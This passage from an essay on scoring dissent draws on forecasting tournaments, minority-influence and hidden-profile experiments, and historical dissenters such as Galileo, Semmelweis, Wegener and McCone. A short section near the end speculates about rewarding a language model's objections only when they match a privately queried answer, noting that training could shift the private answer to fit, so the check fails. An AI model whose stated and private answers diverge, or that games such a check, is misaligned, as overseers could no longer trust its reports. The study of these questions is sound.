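Deliberate padding probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the forecasters didn't know which habits counted. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who expect others to inspect their thinking worry about whether it matches accepted practice, and experiment less. The tags are also weak evidence of good reasoning, because forecasters chose their own and could name a guideline without applying it well.

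The process group's effort to explain did have some benefit. Raters changed their forecasts after 106 of every 1,000 readings of its comments, compared with 82 for the outcome group. In every group, about 85% of the changes were improvements, and the average gain in accuracy per change was the same. So 1,000 readings of the process group's comments produced about 90 improved forecasts and 16 worse ones, compared with about 70 and 12 for the outcome group.

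Readers therefore benefited more in total from the process group's comments, although they had no more reason to trust a comment that had changed their minds. A panel that wants its members to learn from objections has reason to reward clear explanation, but it would be mistaken to assume that the clearest objector is also the most likely to be right. Its members may also be harder to persuade than the raters, who wanted help with their own forecasts and had no group decision to defend.

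### Why one vindication is different

The people accountable for results did best in the tournament, but this is limited support for outcome labels because they were judged on a long series of questions that somebody else had chosen in advance. They stated probabilities, and their misses counted as fully as their hits. An outcome label on Ruth's dissent would depend on one event, which people would probably look back at only because the rocket had broken up.

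In the tournament, a single question was weak evidence of which group forecast better. Over 135 questions, the outcome group's average forecast beat the process group's by 0.05 points per question. The statistics that Chang and colleagues report imply that this difference had a standard deviation of about 0.16 across questions. If the differences followed a bell curve, anyone who judged the two systems by a single question would have had about a 38% chance of preferring the less accurate one. These figures also compare averages over many people, which removes much of the luck in any one person's forecast.

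A single mark also gives a dissenter little to learn from. Forecasters under outcome accountability could try an approach, see how it did over several questions and drop it if it failed. Ruth would learn from her one success that thirteenth launches on Fridays are dangerous. If the panel asked every member for a probability before every launch and scored them all, relying on the calendar would eventually lower her score, though on a slow launch schedule this could take years.

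### Scoring intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have to decide how to treat analysts who disagree with the prevailing view, often without knowing for years who was right. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, found that the American agencies leaned towards judging analysts by process. An official 2007 directive listed eight standards for analysis, such as describing how reliable the sources are and arguing logically. The last was to make accurate judgements, allowing for the information available at the time.

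Tetlock and Mellers warn that scoring only results could reward an analyst who is careless with evidence but lucky on a few big calls, an office version of Ruth's case. It also invites manipulation. When managers at the food company H. J. Heinz earned bonuses only if profits rose from one year to the next, they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth. An analyst could raise her accuracy score by answering easy questions, or by arguing that a wrong forecast was almost right. Analysts might also stay close to the consensus, reasoning that their employer can't fire everybody. Outcome accountability could then reduce dissent, even though contests with a single prize reward people for standing out.

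But colleagues can also turn process accountability against dissenters. If they dislike an analyst's conclusion, they can say that her methods are poor, and the reviewers may share their outlook or be afraid of their boss. Tetlock and Mellers argue that some outcome accountability protects unpopular analysts, because it promises them compensation if they prove right. They compare this to laws that protect whistleblowers. This is the best practical argument for crediting dissenters who prove right, and it doesn't depend on admiring lucky guesses. If the bearings really had been bad, and the rest of the panel had called Colin's reasoning unsound to get rid of him, the pump's failure would have been evidence in his favour that they couldn't control.

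The argument depends on the result showing who was right, and Tetlock and Mellers list several reasons why it may not. A warning can prevent the event it predicts. If an engineer persuades the panel to replace a faulty valve and the rocket flies, a simple outcome label will mark her prediction as wrong. If she persuades the panel to cancel the launch, nobody will find out whether the rocket would have failed. An outcome label can thus favour dissenters who failed to convince anyone over those who prevented a disaster.

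Deadlines also complicate scoring by results. Tetlock and Mellers ask how to score an expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so the expert was wrong about the date but much closer than most others. People who favour scoring results reply that these problems are manageable, and that a rough measure with known faults is better than none.

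In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers use the term "accountability ping-pong" for what happens when critics judge an agency only by its latest mistake. If the agency misses a threat, critics blame it for not connecting the evidence, so it issues more warnings. When a warning turns out to be false, they blame it for seeing connections that weren't there, and it issues fewer. The agency keeps changing how readily it issues warnings without getting any better at telling real threats from false ones.

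The same could happen to a launch panel that rewards vindicated dissent after an accident. Suppose that 10 of 100 rockets are doomed, and that an engineer objects to four of those and to five of the 90 sound ones. After her colleagues praise Ruth, she lowers her threshold and objects to eight of the doomed rockets and 28 of the sound ones. On the standard model of such judgements, she is no better at telling doomed rockets from sound ones. The panel might still be glad of the change and have reason to ask for more warnings, since an exploded rocket costs more than a delay, but that wouldn't mean her judgement had improved.

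Tetlock and Mellers propose that politicians of both parties first agree to stop judging the agencies with hindsight. The agencies would then keep accuracy scores and use them to test how they choose, train and reward analysts. Finally, people with opposing views would join "adversarial collaborations", agreeing beforehand on a test that could change their minds. In their chapter on accountability, Tetlock and Mellers also consider hybrid systems that give more weight to process or to results depending on the task, and they want careful field trials of any reform. The later tournament mildly supports hybrids, since individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group and their comments were nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

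A panel could borrow the idea of agreeing on a test without setting up a full scoring system. Before the launch, Colin and the people who disagreed with him could write down how likely he thought a failure was, which part he expected to fail and what evidence would make him withdraw the objection. If a faulty valve then destroyed the rocket while the pump's bearings held, the note would show that he had been right about the launch but wrong about the pump.

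## Experiments on groups that hear a mistaken dissenter

A panel can gain from an objection that turns out to be wrong, because answering it may make the others look at the evidence again. Mill valued false opinions partly for this reason, and psychologists have tested the idea since the 1980s. Neither an outcome label nor a process label measures this benefit. The experiments used coloured slides, word puzzles and imaginary job candidates, so applying their results to a launch panel is an inference.

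### Blue slides and hidden words

A mistaken minority can mislead people. In a 1969 experiment by Serge Moscovici and others, two members of a group of six were working for the experimenters and called blue slides green. When they did this every time, the other four members answered "green" about 8% of the time, according to *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues, 1990). People judging alone called the slides green less than 1% of the time. When the two called only some of the slides green, they had no influence.

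The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied whether hearing a minority changes how people think, even if they don't adopt its view. In 1985, Nemeth and Kwan had people hear either a majority or a minority call blue stimuli green, then asked them for words they associated with "blue" and "green". People who had heard the minority gave more associations, and less common ones, than people who had heard the majority. The minority was plainly wrong, so an error seems to have made its listeners more inventive, but the word task had no correct answers and so didn't test whether they became more accurate.

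Nemeth and Wachtler (1983), in *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence*, examined whether people found correct answers when searching for a simple figure hidden inside a more complicated one. People who heard a majority's answers either copied them exactly or did as well as they would have alone. People who heard a minority's answers found solutions that the minority hadn't offered, and these tended to be correct.

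A third experiment, which Nemeth and Kwan published in 1987, suggests how this might work. They showed people strings of letters such as "tNOWap" and asked for the first three-letter word they noticed, which was always the obvious one, NOW. They then told each person that either one or three members of a group of four had seen WON, which is NOW backwards. Afterwards everyone searched new strings for as many words as possible. People who thought one member had read backwards searched forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and they found more words. People who thought three members had done so searched mainly backwards and missed words in other directions, so they did no better than people who had heard nothing about the others.

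Nemeth's explanation is that people expect a majority to be right, so they examine the problem from the majority's point of view. They don't expect this of a minority, so hearing its view makes them reconsider the problem without assuming the minority's answer is correct.

The person who saw WON gave a different answer but not a mistaken one, which makes this experiment weaker evidence about wrong dissent. The 1990 study has the same limitation. Participants listened to lists of words and were told that somebody else had noticed the birds before the fruits. Those who were told after each of three lists that one person had done this later recalled 60% of the words. Recall was 39% among those told that three people had done so, and 48% among those told nothing. Hearing about a minority view only once made no reliable difference, and in a second experiment a minority that kept changing its answer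 did not improve recall.

That last result makes it harder to reward both good reasoning and useful dissent. Colin ought to withdraw his objection if someone finds the loose clamp before the launch, but a dissenter who sticks to an error may do more to keep the others thinking than one who wavers.

Nemeth worked on all four experiments, so an independent test is valuable. In *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, Martin and Hewstone (1999) gave people a problem and one of three solutions to it, and said that either a majority or a minority supported that solution. Only one of the three counted as the best. People then worked on a second problem with a similar structure. Those who had read a minority's solution were more likely to find the best answer to the second problem, whichever solution they had read. This supports the claim that an inferior suggestion can help. However, Nemeth's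 theory predicted that people would carry the majority's solution over to the new problem, and they didn't.

### Three people choosing a pilot

Most of these participants worked alone after learning what others had said, whereas panel members have to talk to each other and usually know different things. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a task for such groups, which psychologists now call a hidden profile. All members share some facts, and each also has facts that nobody else has. The best option looks poor to each member alone, and the group can identify it only by pooling its members' facts. In their study, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided.

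Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues used this kind of task in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) to separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who is right. Students in groups of three chose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten good or bad points, such as an ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all.

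| | Candidate C | Each of A, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| On one member's sheet | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
| On all three sheets together | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

C was the best candidate, but the members' sheets made C look like the worst. Every sheet listed all the good points of A, B and D but only two of the six bad ones, and each member had a different two. Every sheet also listed all three of C's bad points, but each member had two of C's good points that the others lacked.

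The students studied their sheets, named a favourite and handed the sheets in. The experimenters then formed some groups that began in agreement and some that didn't. They told each group that one candidate was clearly best on the full information and that its decision had to be unanimous.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
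| Members disagreed and nobody favoured C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed and one favoured C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups in which everyone was wrong did better if their members were wrong in different ways. This is the most direct evidence that mistaken dissent can lead to a better decision, but it isn't strong. If one more of the groups that began in agreement had chosen C, the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant by the test Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used. The evidence that it helps to have someone who favoured C is much stronger.

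Videotapes of the discussions help explain both results. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no facts, because its members stopped once they found that they all liked the same candidate. A dissenter who favoured C didn't make a group talk more than a mistaken dissenter did, but made it talk more about C. Those groups mentioned 77% of the facts about C, compared with 58% when the dissenter was mistaken and 46% when everyone agreed.

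The students who favoured C from the start were close to being lucky dissenters. They had no more information than anyone else, and a simple count of the points on their own sheets favoured the other candidates. When the researchers gave such sheets to 83 other students beforehand, only nine chose C. Some of the dissenters may have had a good reason to give more weight to C's strengths, but a grader who only counted the points would have marked them down. Their groups still did far better than the rest, because someone defended C long enough for the others to mention what they knew.

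### Where the benefit fails to appear

Other experiments have been less favourable to dissent. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) had groups of three choose a professor from three candidates. Groups with a lone dissenter talked for longer and learned more from one another than groups that agreed, whether or not the dissenter was right. But only 5% of the groups with a lone dissenter chose the best candidate, compared with none of the groups that agreed. The rate rose to 50% when all three members had different favourites, but one of them must then have favoured the best candidate, since there were only three to choose from.

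Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that their own task was easier, because C was further ahead of the others and groups needed fewer facts to discover this. If so, a lone objector may help only when a group can find the truth from fairly few facts. Ruth's panel had no report about the valve to pool, so even a long argument might not have saved the rocket.

In 1985, Stasser and Titus also looked for a benefit from disagreement and found none. Their divided groups chose the best option 12% of the time and their united groups 24%. But they had tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, and at most 15 of the 57 groups ended up with the intended pattern of opinions. The divided groups also had two members on each side, so no one dissented alone.

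Minorities have had trouble persuading majorities in open discussion too. Smith (1993), in *Minority and Majority Influence in Freely Interacting Groups*, reviews a 1990 study by Tindale and others in which groups with various splits of opinion debated whether a defendant was guilty. In nine of the 12 splits, the majority moved further away from the minority. Smith points out that the study had no unanimous groups for comparison, so the minority may have kept the majority from moving even further. She also describes a 1983 experiment by Maass and Clark in which people, contrary to the researchers' prediction, thought of no more arguments after reading a minority's case than after reading a majority's.

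The experiments also leave out much of the harm that dissent can cause. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite studies of real working groups in which disagreement led to longer meetings, more conflict and less cohesion, and made people more likely to lose interest in the task or the group. The participants in their own experiments were students who met once, for less than an hour, with a chance of winning a music voucher. They also knew that a correct answer existed and that they had to combine their information to find it. An engineer who objects to a launch has to keep working with the same people, and she can't be sure that the group has the information it needs to find the right answer.

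### Dissent on request

A panel whose members all agree could ask one of them to act as devil's advocate and argue against the plan. There is some evidence that this helps. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews, one a 1990 meta-analysis, which found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate or with dialectical inquiry, a method that sets a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans. Both methods give a discussion more structure, which might account for some of the benefit.

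Sincere dissent may do more than playing devil's advocate. To test this, researchers have to vary the dissenter's sincerity without changing the argument. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some sessions the third, person B, argued for a high sum, using the same words whether he believed in it or the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

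Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, say that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more support for what they already believed. Their own experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, measuring the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Listeners knew that one advocate privately agreed with the assigned position and that another disagreed, but they didn't know what the third thought. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three.

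The devil's advocate known to agree with his assigned position is the most interesting of these, because listeners had no reason to think he was pretending. Even so, being told to object seems to have weakened his objection. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says you can't argue with someone who is playing a role. A sincere dissenter might be persuaded or persuade you, but someone assigned to dissent will probably keep objecting until the meeting ends.

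Rewarding dissent can lead people to discount it. For example, if a panel pays a bonus for every objection, colleagues can attribute each objection to the bonus. A language model trained to object a fixed share of the time would be much like a permanent devil's advocate, and people who knew about its training might treat it as one. This is an inference, since all the dissenters in these experiments were people or scripts that passed for people. The experiments also don't show whether the sincerity of one model's objection would affect another model's response.

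Sincerity is also hard to define for a model. One rough test would be the separate query Mansuri and colleagues used to find out which answer a model favours when nobody else will see it. Developers could reward an objection only if it matched that answer. But training might then change the private answer to fit the objection, and the test would no longer be useful.

### Scoring the effect on listeners

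These experiments suggest a third way to score dissent, by how much it improved the listeners' search or decision. Chang and colleagues did something similar when they counted how many forecasts became more accurate after somebody read a comment. In the pilot experiment, the score for each kind of dissent would be the success rate of groups with that dissent minus the rate of groups that agreed. Mistaken dissent would score 19 percentage points, and dissent in favour of C would score 55. These figures are rough because the experimenters couldn't form the groups entirely at random.

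To score a single objection, the panel could estimate the chance of failure before and after hearing it. The objection's score would be the improvement in the panel's Brier score. Suppose Ruth's panel put the chance at 10% both before and after her remarks about Friday and the number thirteen. If the rocket breaks up, the panel's Brier score is 1.62 both times, so Ruth scores zero. An outcome label would give her full credit for the same vote, even though nobody learned anything from her argument or checked anything because of it.

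Scoring only the decision still makes Colin's score depend on the result of one launch. If he had persuaded his panel to raise its estimate of the chance of failure from 10% to 30%, its Brier score would have risen from 0.02 to 0.18 when the rocket flew, and he would have lost 0.16 points. If the rocket had failed, the same argument would have gained him 0.64 points.

Scoring the search avoids this, because the panel can record before the launch whether an objection led anyone to mention a new fact or order a check. If Colin's objection had made somebody take the test rig apart, he would have scored well for a false claim. But his colleagues overruled him, so he would score little more than Ruth. Any such score partly measures how the audience responds. A dissenter could also raise it by wasting time. The groups with a lone dissenter in Brodbeck and colleagues' study show that people can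 talk longer and learn more while still choosing badly.

It is also hard to know what the listeners would have done without the dissent. A launch panel meets once, and its members may be wrong about what changed their minds. Researchers could test this more easily with language models by running the same team on the same problem a hundred times with a dissenting message and a hundred times without it. If the team found the right answer 26 times with the message and 7 times without it, the message would score 19 points even if its own answer was wrong. But a remark about Friday the thirteenth that made the models recheck their work would score the same as a sound argument with the same effect.

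## Historical dissenters who were right with faulty arguments

Ruth gave one bad argument. Real dissenters usually give several arguments, and good and bad ones can appear in the same book or memo. Galileo, Ignaz Semmelweis, Alfred Wegener and John McCone were each right about something important but got part of the reasoning wrong.

### Galileo and the tides

In his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), Galileo argued that the Earth spins on its axis and travels around the Sun. At the end he listed the tides among his three best arguments, according to the history podcast Intellectual Mathematics.

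Galileo's idea seems to have come from the way water in a boat keeps going and piles up at the bow when the boat stops, as Büttner (2014) explains in *Defeated by the tides*. Galileo thought the seas did something similar. At midnight, the Earth's rotation carries a sea in the same direction as the Earth's journey around the Sun, so the two speeds add. At noon, the rotation carries the sea the other way, so the speeds partly cancel. Each sea therefore speeds up and slows down once a day, and he believed this made the water slosh.

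On its own, this gives one high tide a day, but most coasts have two. Galileo attributed the difference to the shapes and depths of the sea basins. He dismissed the Moon's influence as "childish" and "occult", although people had known for centuries that the tides follow the Moon's cycle. The theory also fits badly with an argument he used elsewhere in the book. Opponents said that a stone dropped on a spinning Earth would land far to the west, because the ground would move hundreds of metres while the stone fell. Galileo gave a good answer, that the stone already shares the ground's motion, but it is hard to see why the sea wouldn't share it too.

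Historians still argue about how bad Galileo's theory of the tides was. In *Re-examining Galileo's Theory of Tides*, Paolo Palmieri complains that historians who lacked the mathematics have oversimplified it, and that scientists have dismissed it, probably without reading all the original sources. *Galileo's Tidal Theory* (2007) notes that Galileo left important parts unexplained, so people have long disputed how the theory was supposed to work. Someone scoring Galileo's reasoning could easily end up scoring another person's reconstruction of it.

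It is also unclear why Galileo left evidence in his favour out of the *Dialogue*. In early 1630, a correspondent in Madrid told him that some seas have one high tide a day, though not the Atlantic, where he had once assumed this happened. Reviewers who look for selective use of evidence could be surprised by this omission, because they expect people to hide facts that hurt their case.

Galileo's telescope gave him better arguments, but they couldn't settle whether the Earth moves. He had seen Venus go through a full set of phases, like the Moon's, which Ptolemy's system could not explain. But Tycho Brahe had already proposed a system in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth, and it explained the phases just as well. Graney (2017), in *Strange Tales of Galileo and Proving*, concludes that no telescopic observation of the time was likely to prove that the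 Earth moves. A moving Earth should also make the nearer stars appear to shift over the year, but astronomers didn't measure such a shift until the 1830s. A person could therefore reasonably prefer Tycho's system in 1632.

### Semmelweis and childbed fever

In the 1840s, Semmelweis worked at the Vienna General Hospital, which had two maternity clinics. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second, and the day a woman arrived largely determined which clinic admitted her. From 1841 to 1846, 1,989 of 20,042 mothers died in the first clinic (9.9%), compared with 691 of 17,791 in the second (3.9%). Semmelweis reported these figures in his 1861 book on childbed fever.

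In March 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same kind of damage as the dead mothers' bodies. Students often went from autopsies to deliveries, while the midwives did no autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that the students were carrying particles from corpses on their hands, and in mid-May he began making them wash in a chlorine solution. The death rate among the first clinic's mothers fell from 18.3% in April to 2.2% in June and 1.2% in July. In 1848, 45 of 3,556 mothers died in the first clinic and 43 of 3,219 in the second, or 1.3% in each.

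A critic could reasonably have doubted the figures in the summer of 1847. The first clinic's death rate had varied widely before, rising from 7.8% in 1841 to 15.8% in 1842, so a few good months might have been luck. By the end of 1848, luck was much harder to believe as an explanation, because a gap that had lasted for years had closed.

Semmelweis's explanation was weaker than his figures. After several patients seemed to catch the fever from a woman with cancer of the womb, he widened his theory from corpses to decaying organic matter of any kind. He insisted such matter caused every case of childbed fever and sometimes formed inside the mother's body. Many doctors thought the disease had several causes, including bad air, and they could point to outbreaks in hospitals where nobody did autopsies. Because Semmelweis waited so long to publish his book, some doctors knew his theory only from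 early second-hand reports and thought he blamed corpses alone.

An outcome label for Semmelweis would depend on which of his claims it covered. Within about eighteen months, events had vindicated his claim that washing saves lives. His claim about decaying matter needed major correction decades later, once researchers had identified the bacteria responsible. It would be unfair to fail him for not knowing about bacteria, but a grader in 1848 could have objected to the words "every case". The same grader could have approved of the washing without accepting any theory of why it worked.

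### Wegener and the missing force

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to similar fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the ocean. Other scientists thought animals had crossed on land bridges, which later sank. Wegener replied that continental rock is lighter than the rock of the sea floor, so a bridge made of it would not have sunk.

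Wegener had much more trouble explaining what moved the continents. According to Brooklyn College's *Plate Tectonics*, he suggested that the Earth's rotation pushed them away from the poles and towards the equator, and that the pull of the Sun and Moon dragged the Americas westward.

Both forces exist, but they are far too weak. One scientist calculated that if they were strong enough to move continents, the Earth would stop rotating in less than a year, according to *Wegener and the Continental Drift Hypothesis Issues*, a course text from the City University of New York. The tides do slow the Earth down, but they lengthen the day by only about two thousandths of a second per century. At that rate it would take some four billion years to stop the planet, which suggests that the tidal force fell short by a factor of billions.

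Critics also doubted that a stronger force would have helped. They believed that ocean-floor rock would not give way until the pressure on it passed a threshold, and that continental granite would break first. A continent pushed against the sea floor would therefore fold up instead of ploughing through. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys made a related objection in his 1924 textbook, calling drift "impossible". According to the Linda Hall Library's profile of him, he thought a small force could not push a continent across a sea floor that resisted enough to raise mountains.

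This was good physics, and it correctly ruled out ploughing. But nobody had shown that ploughing was the only way continents could move. In the late 1920s the geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents deep in the Earth might carry them along, and in modern plate tectonics the continents and much of the sea floor travel together.

Some critics attacked Wegener's method as well as his physics. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a collection of early reactions, quotes a 1922 review by Philip Lake, who wrote that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". Another critic accused him of starting with an idea and searching the literature for evidence to support it. Someone grading his reasoning strictly might have marked him down for this even if the forces he proposed had been strong enough to move continents. But a one-sided book can still contain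 good evidence, and Lake's complaint gave readers no reason to doubt that the rocks matched.

Jeffreys published new editions of his textbook until 1976 and never accepted continental drift. His objection was reasonable in 1924 but poor by 1976, when the evidence for drift was overwhelming. A process label should therefore specify when the dissenter made the argument, even if the argument never changed.

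### McCone and the missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union was shipping large quantities of weapons to Cuba. On 19 September, the American intelligence agencies concluded in a formal estimate that the Soviets were unlikely to put nuclear missiles there. McCone, the director of the CIA, had been warning since August that they might. On 14 October, an American U-2 spy plane photographed three launch sites under construction.

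McCone's warnings are recorded in documents written before anyone knew whether he was right. CIA's *Part I Prelude to Crisis*, a collection of declassified papers, includes a memorandum of 21 August in which he listed Cuba as a possible location for medium-range missiles. He was on his honeymoon in France when U-2 photographs showed that the Soviets were building anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba. The State Department's *420. Editorial Note* summarizes the cables he sent to his deputy. On 7 September he wrote that he had a "hunch" that the United States might face Soviet missiles aimed at its territory. Three days later he argued that such expensive air defences were hard to explain unless they were meant to hide something like ballistic missiles from spy planes. On 20 September he objected to the estimate, saying that the Soviets might take unexpected risks to get such a strong bargaining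 position.

He sounded more certain in later years. The CIA's declassified history of his directorship quotes him recalling that the "obvious purpose" of the anti-aircraft missiles was to blind the Americans, and that there was nothing left to ship to Cuba except offensive missiles. Hindsight bias may have made him remember his argument as stronger than it was, so a grader should use the cables instead.

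Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimate, admits in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that it was wrong but defends the way the board reached it. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed the reports from observers in Cuba and found eight that could be related to offensive missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts stop and reconsider, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. With no direct evidence, the board relied on past Soviet behavior. The Soviets had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how angry Americans were about Cuba, so a move this dangerous seemed out of character.

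Kent also explains why the board didn't just warn of the worst. If analysts always do that, their readers will either stop listening or panic. He concludes that the board failed to foresee Khrushchev's decision because it "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He even finds some comfort in the result, since the Americans reacted as strongly as the board had expected and Khrushchev had to back down. But calling the decision a mistake is partly a judgement by outcome, and the gamble didn't fail completely, because Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange.

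McCone's argument from the air defences depends on how likely the Soviets were to send them without nuclear missiles to hide, and he and the analysts disagreed about that likelihood. Russell Jack Smith, who ran the CIA's current-intelligence office, recalled that the Soviets were handing out these anti-aircraft missiles "like candy", and *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013) describes sceptics who saw them as the usual hardware for a Soviet satellite country. Suppose the chance of nuclear missiles was 10% before the air defences were discovered, and the Soviets were certain to send air defences if they planned to hide nuclear missiles. The discovery would raise the chance to only 12% if they were 80% likely to send air defences anyway, but to 36% if they were 20% likely to.

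Later evidence favours the analysts on this point. According to Knowt's *US Intelligence in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a set of unsigned study notes, Moscow decided to send the air defences in April 1962, before it had considered sending nuclear missiles. The notes are a weak source, but if their dates are right, the Soviets did not originally choose the air defences to protect nuclear missiles. McCone was partly right about motive. According to the CIA history, Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba and make up for American nuclear superiority. McCone had recognised the second aim, but he also expected Khrushchev to use the missiles to bargain over Berlin, and the history finds that Khrushchev wasn't directly attempting that kind of extortion.

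Both sides also misjudged where the Soviets would put such weapons. McCone doubted that Khrushchev would trust his allies in Eastern Europe with missiles that could reach Moscow, and the estimate called a base in Cuba incompatible with Soviet practice. But the Soviets had stationed medium-range missiles in East Germany for a few months in 1959. The CIA history faults Kent's board for not taking this into account, but the publications it cites on the deployment date from 2001. A grader would have to find out what the Americans knew in 1962 about the missiles in East Germany before marking either side down.

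Historians and former officials disagree about how much credit McCone deserves. James Blight and David Welch write that his judgement "holds no interesting general lesson for intelligence assessment". Clark Clifford, who sat on the president's intelligence advisory board, called McCone's warnings emotional and impressionistic. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, was more generous. He thought McCone understood Khrushchev better than the rest of the administration did because both men believed strongly in the political value of nuclear weapons.

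If Bundy is right, McCone had something like the technician's trained ear. But he was well known for distrusting the Soviet Union, and a person who always expects the worst of an opponent will sometimes be right. You would need a list of his other warnings to tell which explanation fits.

McCone's dissent is easier to defend if it was a request for more reconnaissance. Even a 12% chance of nuclear missiles justified a few more flights. The administration had restricted U-2 flights in September for fear of losing a plane, and on 4 October McCone protested that nobody had photographed western Cuba for a month. Officials approved a flight on 9 October, and it found the missiles five days later. Refugee reports had also drawn attention to the area, so he can't take all the credit. His dissent would still score well for improving the search, even if his inference about air defences scored poorly.

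### Judging 1962 by later rules

Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, compares Kent's defence with what the CIA now teaches its analysts, which is to list their assumptions, consider several explanations and mention unlikely outcomes that would be disastrous. Kent thought a list of things the Soviets might do was little use to anyone who had to make plans. Smith explains that analysts in 1962 were under pressure to commit to one answer, and that senior policymakers have increasingly asked for a range of scenarios since at least the mid-1990s. A grader who failed the 1962 estimate for not offering such a range would be applying a later standard.

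Another of Smith's criticisms is fair by the standards of the time. The board assumed that Moscow understood how strongly Americans felt about Cuba, and Smith finds no sign in Kent's article that anyone questioned this. Kent stressed the importance of seeing the world as the other side did, so it would have been fair to ask him how he knew what the Soviets saw.

### Scoring the arguments separately

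A process label is a single mark for all these arguments. A strict grader might require every argument to be sound, while a lenient one might accept a dissent if its best argument was good enough.

| Dissenter | Outcome label soon afterwards | Outcome label today | Strict process label | Lenient process label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | Undecided | Credit | None | Doubtful |
| Semmelweis | Credit for washing | Credit for washing | None | Credit |
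| Wegener | Undecided | Credit | None | Credit |
| McCone | Credit | Credit | None | Credit for asking for flights |

The combined label can't be assigned until the outcome is known. Today, none of the four would get any credit under the strict rule, but at least three would get some under the lenient one. The strict rule would discard the evidence of matching rocks along with the proposed forces that were too weak, and the Vienna mortality figures along with a theory they didn't depend on.

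The lenient rule is better, but it would reward a dissenter for including one respectable argument among many bad ones. A more useful test is to remove the bad argument and ask how far the others still support the conclusion. Without his proposed forces, Wegener still has strong evidence that the continents moved, but no explanation of why. Semmelweis's case loses very little. Without his argument from the tides, Galileo has a good case against Ptolemy and good answers to claims that the Earth can't move, but no proof that it does. Ruth's conclusion has no support left.

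This test can be too generous, because a bad mechanism is sometimes a reason to doubt the claim. Suppose the rocks and fossils had persuaded a geologist that drift was 33% likely, or odds of 1 to 2. If she thought that Wegener's two forces covered 30% of the ways continents might move, refuting them should multiply the odds by 0.7, leaving drift 26% likely. But if she thought that 95% of the possible ways involved ploughing through the sea floor, ruling out ploughing should leave drift only about 2% likely. The numbers are invented, but they show how sensible people could accept Wegener's evidence and still reject his conclusion, because they knew of too few ways for a continent to move.

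Removing a faulty argument changes the record of how the dissenter reasoned. Galileo was proud of his mistaken theory of tides, and if that theory convinced him, his better arguments are better evidence of the strength of his case than of his judgement. An archive should therefore score each argument separately and record how much weight the dissenter gave it. It could add an overall score later, once somebody has decided what that score is for.

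### The dissenters people forget

All four men are famous because they were right, so we can't learn from their stories how often people who argue like them are right. Earlier reports from Cuba give some idea of the wrong claims that such stories leave out. American intelligence received more than 200 reports from human sources about nuclear weapons or ballistic missiles in Cuba before January 1962, months before Khrushchev thought of sending any, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*. The few accurate sightings that arrived in the autumn looked much like the false ones. An informant who had reported missiles every month from January 1961 would have been wrong 20 times before the first missiles arrived in September 1962.

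Senator Kenneth Keating was closer to Ruth than McCone was. On 31 August he said there might be Soviet rocket installations in Cuba, about two weeks before the first ballistic missiles arrived. On 10 October he claimed there were six missile bases, and he refused to tell McCone how he knew. McCone later decided that Keating had no sources and was using "an Irishman's intuition", though another CIA official was sure Keating got his information from Cuban exiles. Keating would probably get credit for his October claim under an outcome label, but nobody could say what his reasoning was.

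Some dissenters used the same kind of evidence for both right and wrong conclusions. The Australian geologist Samuel Warren Carey defended continental drift when few others did. He then argued that the continents had separated because the whole Earth was expanding, partly because they seemed to fit together better on a smaller globe. He held this mistaken view for the rest of his life. Galileo also attacked a Jesuit astronomer who had correctly placed comets beyond the Moon, and suggested that comets might be optical effects.

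A fairer collection would start with dissents recorded before the results were known. Intelligence estimates are one source, because an agency that disagreed could record its view in a footnote. A researcher who gathered every such footnote from a given decade would get the failed dissents along with the successful ones. The collection would not include McCone's objection, because he argued by cable and the agencies approved the September estimate without dissent.

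## What a model learns when right conclusions are rewarded

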